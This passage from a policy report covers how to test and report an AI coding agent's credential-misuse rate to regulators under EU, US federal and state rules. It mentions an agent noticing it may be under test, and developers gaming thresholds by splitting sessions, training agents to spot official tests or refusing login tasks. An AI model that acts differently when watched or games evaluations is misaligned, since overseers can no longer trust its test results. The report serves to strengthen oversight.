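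Greenblatt also presents the main counterargument, which is that evidence will often be scarce and companies can avoid looking for more. If companies bear the burden of proof, a lack of evidence is a reason to stop, whereas a risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects that in practice they will write bad safety cases and that pointing this out won't be enough to make anyone act. Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism echoes an old complaint about "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. In their view, a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

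A statistical test partly protects against the bias that worries Greenblatt. If the company fixes the property, the number of runs and the pass mark in advance, the agent can fail the test, and nobody can dismiss the violations afterwards. But the company still chooses the hazards, the tickets and θ, and it can omit versions that failed. Greenblatt would accept a safety case as part of a risk report in which others criticize it. For the coding agent, that report would contain the seven claims, every version tested, the violations found and any evidence that the agent recognized the tests.

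## Stating the result to a regulator

The coding agent's company chose its own tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 and confidence level of 95%. None of the main official texts on frontier AI in Europe and the United States sets either number. Under these texts, developers are mostly expected to justify their own criteria and show some of their evidence. Because there is no standard form for reporting a statistical result, a developer has to spell out what its result covers.

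### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's requirements are the most detailed. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers can choose another way to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties themselves since August 2026. The Code's safety and security chapter is for model providers, so the coding agent's company would fall under it only if it had built one of the most capable models itself.

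Under Measure 3.4, a provider estimates the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a single word. The Code's examples include a score of "moderate" and a table entry that combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. A statistical bound could support a numerical estimate, but a provider does not have to supply one.

Measure 4.1 lets providers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. For most risks, these must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and providers may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. Providers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that tests missed some of the model's abilities, that the model improves after the assessment, or that someone gets around the safeguards. A 95% upper limit allows only for chance in the sample, so it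 can't be the whole margin. To allow for a real failure rate twice the tested one, the company would have to show a limit of 0.05% in its tests, which takes 5,990 clean sessions instead of 2,995.

Before release, the provider sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risk and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of how the provider ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Five samples help a reader understand a test but reveal little about rare failures. If an agent misused credentials in 1% of sessions, five random sessions would have only about a 5% chance of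 including any misuse. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing any misuse.

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be rigorous, which means that the results are accurate for the test setting, are a reasonable guide to behavior outside it, and are reproducible. The glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as ways to show accuracy in the test setting, but it gives no sample size, so one provider could call 50 runs enough and another 5,000. To show that the results are a reasonable guide to behavior elsewhere, it suggests documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Providers must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they search early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable.

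### Guidance for evaluators

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has drafted AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It does not appear to have published a final version, and international guidance from July 2026 still links to the draft.

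*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. It advises evaluators to report standard errors or intervals with their results, use a power analysis to choose the number of test items, and record the settings they tried and discarded. It also describes preregistration, agreeing on methods before collecting data, as best practice.

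The network's guidance does not cover agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. The coding agent's test involves all three, so the guidance applies to it only by analogy. Its advice to adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final result is still directly useful. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final result. That would be 2,400 to 3,600 of the company's 12,000 tickets, and even the plan that allows no violations needs 2,995. The company should first work out how many tickets the final test needs and then tune the agent on the rest.

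### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework that includes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk of a catastrophe must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify what probability meets that standard. This seems deliberate, since a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that did not prescribe particular standards.

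Two other duties could give a statistical claim legal weight. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promised there to release an agent only after showing a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the promise would be binding. This also gives developers a reason to leave such numbers out. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

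New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and copies much of this. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A new state office can issue regulations, possibly including further reporting requirements, and might use this power to require a standard form for test results, which California's law does not provide. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register with the office by the day the law takes effect. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

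California may go further. A press release from the Governor, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not yet law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that two recently signed bills create a scheme for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, but that neither requires developers to be audited. It adds that no current rule sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

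### Numerical targets in older industries

Other industries have official failure rates. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels for a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each level corresponds to a range of rates for dangerous failures.

| Level | Failure probability per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
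|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level, and with it the tolerated failure rate, based on how bad an accident would be and how often people would be exposed to it. An annex on statistical testing of software gives the number of failure-free demands that would support each band. For a rate below 10⁻⁴, the number is about 30,000 at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%, as the formula for clean runs predicts. But the calculated rates mainly cover random hardware faults. For design mistakes, including those in software, the standard relies mostly on prescribed development methods, which get stricter at higher levels.

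The coding agent would do badly on this scale. At the tolerated rate, its two misuses a day come to 0.083 an hour. Level 1, the lowest, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years. The agent could meet it only if fewer than about 1 in 8,300 misuses were dangerous. Many misuses may well be harmless, but the company would have to show that.

In aviation, regulators expect failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, which they take to mean about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. To demonstrate this, manufacturers supplement test flights with measured failure rates of components and an analysis of how failures spread. They must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. For software, the industry standard DO-178C sets objectives for requirements, reviews and tests instead of assigning a failure rate, and it sets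 more objectives where a fault would do more harm.

A numerical target can be useful even if testing alone can't show that a system meets it, provided that engineers understand the design well enough to supply the rest of the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands machine learning systems this well. If an AI regulator copied aviation's 10⁻⁹ target, developers would probably reach it by multiplying estimates that nobody could check.

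### A model statement

Suppose the company wants a result that allows for a few failures and for errors in scoring. It plans 7,400 sessions and will clear the agent if at most two fail. It could summarize the result like this:

*For version 4.2 of the agent, on tasks drawn at random from last year's work tickets, the probability that a session of up to 200 steps includes a credential misuse is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence.*

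The details would go in a table, with invented figures here.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 and its system prompt, at temperature 1; command line, file editor and internal network; no human approval; no memory between sessions |
| Property | A session fails if the agent submits a credential that is not on the ticket's list to any program or service that checks credentials |
| Test distribution | Random tickets from last year's 12,000, none of them used for tuning; one session per ticket; dummy credentials in place of real ones |
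| Planned test | 7,400 sessions, at most two failures; plan filed with an outside evaluator before the first session |
| Stopping rule | Run all 7,400 sessions and analyze the results once |
| Actual runs | 7,400 started, 7,399 with complete logs |
| Failures | One confirmed violation, and one broken log counted as a violation |
| Scoring error | Scorers caught all 200 violations inserted among the logs; people read every flagged session |
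| Upper limit | 0.0995%, at 95% confidence, including uncertainty about scoring |
| Other attempts | None under this plan |
| Signs of test awareness | In 296 sessions (4%), neither failure among them, the agent wrote that it might be in a test |
| Expected exposure | 2,000 sessions a day for 90 days, or 180,000 in all; at the tolerated rate, 180 misuses on average |
| Untested assumptions | New tickets resemble last year's; the agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test; real violations are as easy to detect as inserted ones |
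| Not covered | Attackers; leaks of passwords the agent has read; all other hazards |
| Expiry | After 90 days; on any change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions; above 2,000 sessions a day; after an alarm from monitoring |

The upper limit comes from splitting the 5% error limit equally between two estimates. Since the scorers caught all 200 inserted violations, the company can say with 97.5% confidence that they catch at least 98.1% of violations. With two failures detected in 7,400 sessions, it can also say with 97.5% confidence that the rate of detected failures is at most 0.0976%. Dividing this rate by 98.1% gives just under 0.1%. With the same scoring check, 3,000 sessions with no detected failures would give about 0.125%, which is above the tolerated rate.

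A regulator can use this table to redo the calculation under other assumptions. For example, leaving out the 296 sessions in which the agent mentioned a test raises the limit to 0.104%. A reader who saw only the summary sentence would not know how close the result is to the tolerated rate.

At 24 minutes a session, the test takes about 30 hours on a hundred machines and costs $37,000 to $111,000 at Bhardwaj's prices. The company would have to pay this again whenever the statement expires. The expiry conditions are the foreseeable conditions in Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, and they resemble the triggers in Measure 7.6, which requires an updated report after further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the provider itself changes a model that is on sale, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models,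 it must normally update the report every six months even if nothing major has happened.

### Common misstatements

"The agent is 95% safe" confuses the confidence level with the share of sessions that go well. It would mean that 5% of sessions go wrong, or 100 a day for this company, when the test supports a limit of two a day on average. The company should report a failure probability of at most 0.1% per session and explain that the procedure behind this figure wrongly clears an unacceptable agent at most 5% of the time.

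A regulator can't judge the failure probability from a report of no failures without the number of sessions and some evidence that the scoring would have caught a failure. If the scoring is perfect, a company with 20 clean sessions could write, "We found no violations in 20 randomly chosen sessions, so the failure probability could be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence."

A third mistake, easier to miss because the number is right, is to leave out the test distribution. A customer who reads "The agent misuses credentials in at most 0.1% of sessions" will assume that the figure applies to its own work, but its rate could be ten times higher if stray keys are ten times as common in its repositories. The claim should include "on tasks drawn at random from our own tickets last year" in the same sentence, because people will quote the sentence without the table.

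The observed rate is 0.027% (two failures in 7,400 sessions), less than a third of the 0.1% upper limit. Companies may also be tempted to report this rate. It is a reasonable best guess before allowing for missed violations, but only the 0.1% can be reported as "at most".

Any of these sentences could matter legally if it concerned a catastrophic risk. A court might accept "95% safe" as an honest mistake. The company would find it harder to defend a bound stated without its task distribution as reasonable if its own records showed that customers' work was very different from the test tasks.

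### Who should set θ and α

The tolerated rate, θ, is a judgment about how much harm people should have to accept, so a developer shouldn't set it alone when others would bear the harm. If the coding agent can damage only the company's own systems, the company can reasonably choose θ itself. Once customers use the agent, they should have a say, perhaps through their contracts. If it could harm people who never agreed to the risk, a regulator should choose θ. But both the EU Code and the California law currently leave the thresholds to developers.

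Whoever sets θ can derive it from exposure and severity. Let N be the number of sessions a year, h the probability that a violation leads to serious harm, and H the average number of serious harms a year that people will accept. The expected number of serious harms is Nph, where p is the failure probability, so the tolerated rate should be

θ = H / (N h).

Suppose the company runs 730,000 sessions a year, 1 misuse in 10,000 does serious harm, and the company will accept one such event in ten years. Then θ is 0.1 / 73, or about 0.14%, so the company's choice of 0.1% is reasonable. If the company sells the agent and customers run 10 million sessions a year, θ falls to 0.01%, and the simplest test requires 29,956 clean sessions. A rate that was acceptable at release can therefore become unacceptable even if the agent does not change, which is why the model statement expires when use grows.

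The weak point is h, the probability that a misuse leads to serious harm. If the company has no evidence about h, it has to assume that every misuse leads to serious harm. The tolerated rate of misuse for its own 730,000 sessions is then about 1 in 7 million, which is far lower than ordinary testing can demonstrate. In that case, drills that show the company can undo a misuse may be more useful than testing more sessions.

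A false clearance harms the public, while a false refusal costs the developer money. So it makes sense for a regulator to set α, the limit on the risk of false clearance, and for the developer to choose β, the limit on the risk of false refusal, along with the better rate p₁ and the number of runs. A developer that wants a smaller risk of false refusal can pay for more runs.

θ probably matters more to a regulator than α. The 5% chance of false clearance applies to an agent that is barely unacceptable. An agent twice as bad, failing in 0.2% of sessions, would complete 2,995 sessions without a violation only about 0.25% of the time. For severe harms, a regulator can ask for 99% confidence, which requires about 50% more sessions. Repeated applications are a bigger concern. If a company with an unacceptable agent applies every 90 days, the chance that it is wrongly cleared at least once in a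 year is up to 19%. A regulator could reduce this by requiring a higher confidence level after each failure.

### Making selective reporting harder

Everything in the model statement could be true and still mislead if the company had tested nine other versions and mentioned only this one. Medical researchers had the same problem with unpublished trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. A registry for AI tests could work similarly. Before the first session, the company would file the version of the agent, the rule for violations, the number of sessions, the pass mark and the scoring method. The regulator would then supply the random numbers that select the tickets, so the company couldn't choose easy ones.

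The company could still run as many private trials as it liked. These would not weaken the result of a registered test, because that test uses fresh sessions, and an unacceptable version has at most a 5% chance of passing it, however the company chose that version. But the company could undermine this protection by registering several tests and reporting only one. Every registered test should therefore have a public result, and a test without one should count as failed. Otherwise a company could stop a test after the third violation and blame a technical fault.

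If the company expects to register several versions, it should say so and divide α among them. If it discloses the versions but doesn't divide α, a reader can still make the correction.

Registration can't show that the company reported its sessions honestly, so outside evaluators should repeat part of the test. A full repeat would be best but doubles the cost. Running 300 new sessions will probably expose an agent that fails in 1% of sessions, but it is nearly useless for checking a borderline report. Two violations in 300 sessions would still be suspicious, since an agent that fails in 0.1% of sessions produces two or more only about 4% of the time. Evaluators should use tickets new to the company, in case it tuned its agent to the old ones. They should also rescore some of the original logs.

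Existing rules provide parts of this. The EU Code calls for outside testing and random samples, and defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The California law only requires a large developer to summarize the extent to which outsiders were involved. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration and records of discarded settings, but only as advice to evaluators, and no public registry supports it. A developer could close part of the gap by promising in its framework to register its tests. California and New York would then hold it to that promise.

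### The case for and against fixed thresholds

If regulators leave θ to developers, each developer can choose a rate that its model already meets. A fixed threshold prevents this. It also lets customers compare products, lets developers know in advance what they have to prove, and makes the argument about acceptable harm public, so people who don't build the systems can take part. Industry has worked with such numbers under IEC 61508 for decades.

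One objection is that regulators don't know enough yet, and a threshold written into law today might concern a kind of failure that hardly matters in two years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The California law deals with this by letting companies design their own practices and giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

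Developers can also meet a threshold without making anything safer. If misuse is equally likely at every step and the limit is 0.1% per session, a company whose agent misuses a credential in 0.2% of its 200-step sessions could split each session into two of 100 steps. The rate per session would fall to about 0.1%, but the agent would misuse as many credentials as before. A limit on misuses per year, or per completed ticket, would prevent this. Other tricks are harder to rule out, such as training an agent to recognize the official test or to refuse any task that involves a login.

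A fixed threshold also works only for harms that somebody can count. A 0.1% limit on credential misuse is testable in a day or two. For an attack that kills thousands, the acceptable probability is so low that no feasible test could show that developers meet it, so they would have to rely on expert judgment. The number might then make their claim look more certain than it is.

These objections are good reasons to limit fixed thresholds to frequent, countable harms that a company can undo, and to require a full safety case where the harm could be catastrophic. They are much weaker reasons not to fix the other parts of the procedure. A regulator could immediately require registration, a minimum confidence level and a statement like the one above, and let developers propose θ. After a year or two it would have comparable results from many systems and could set thresholds knowing what developers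 can achieve and what the tests cost.
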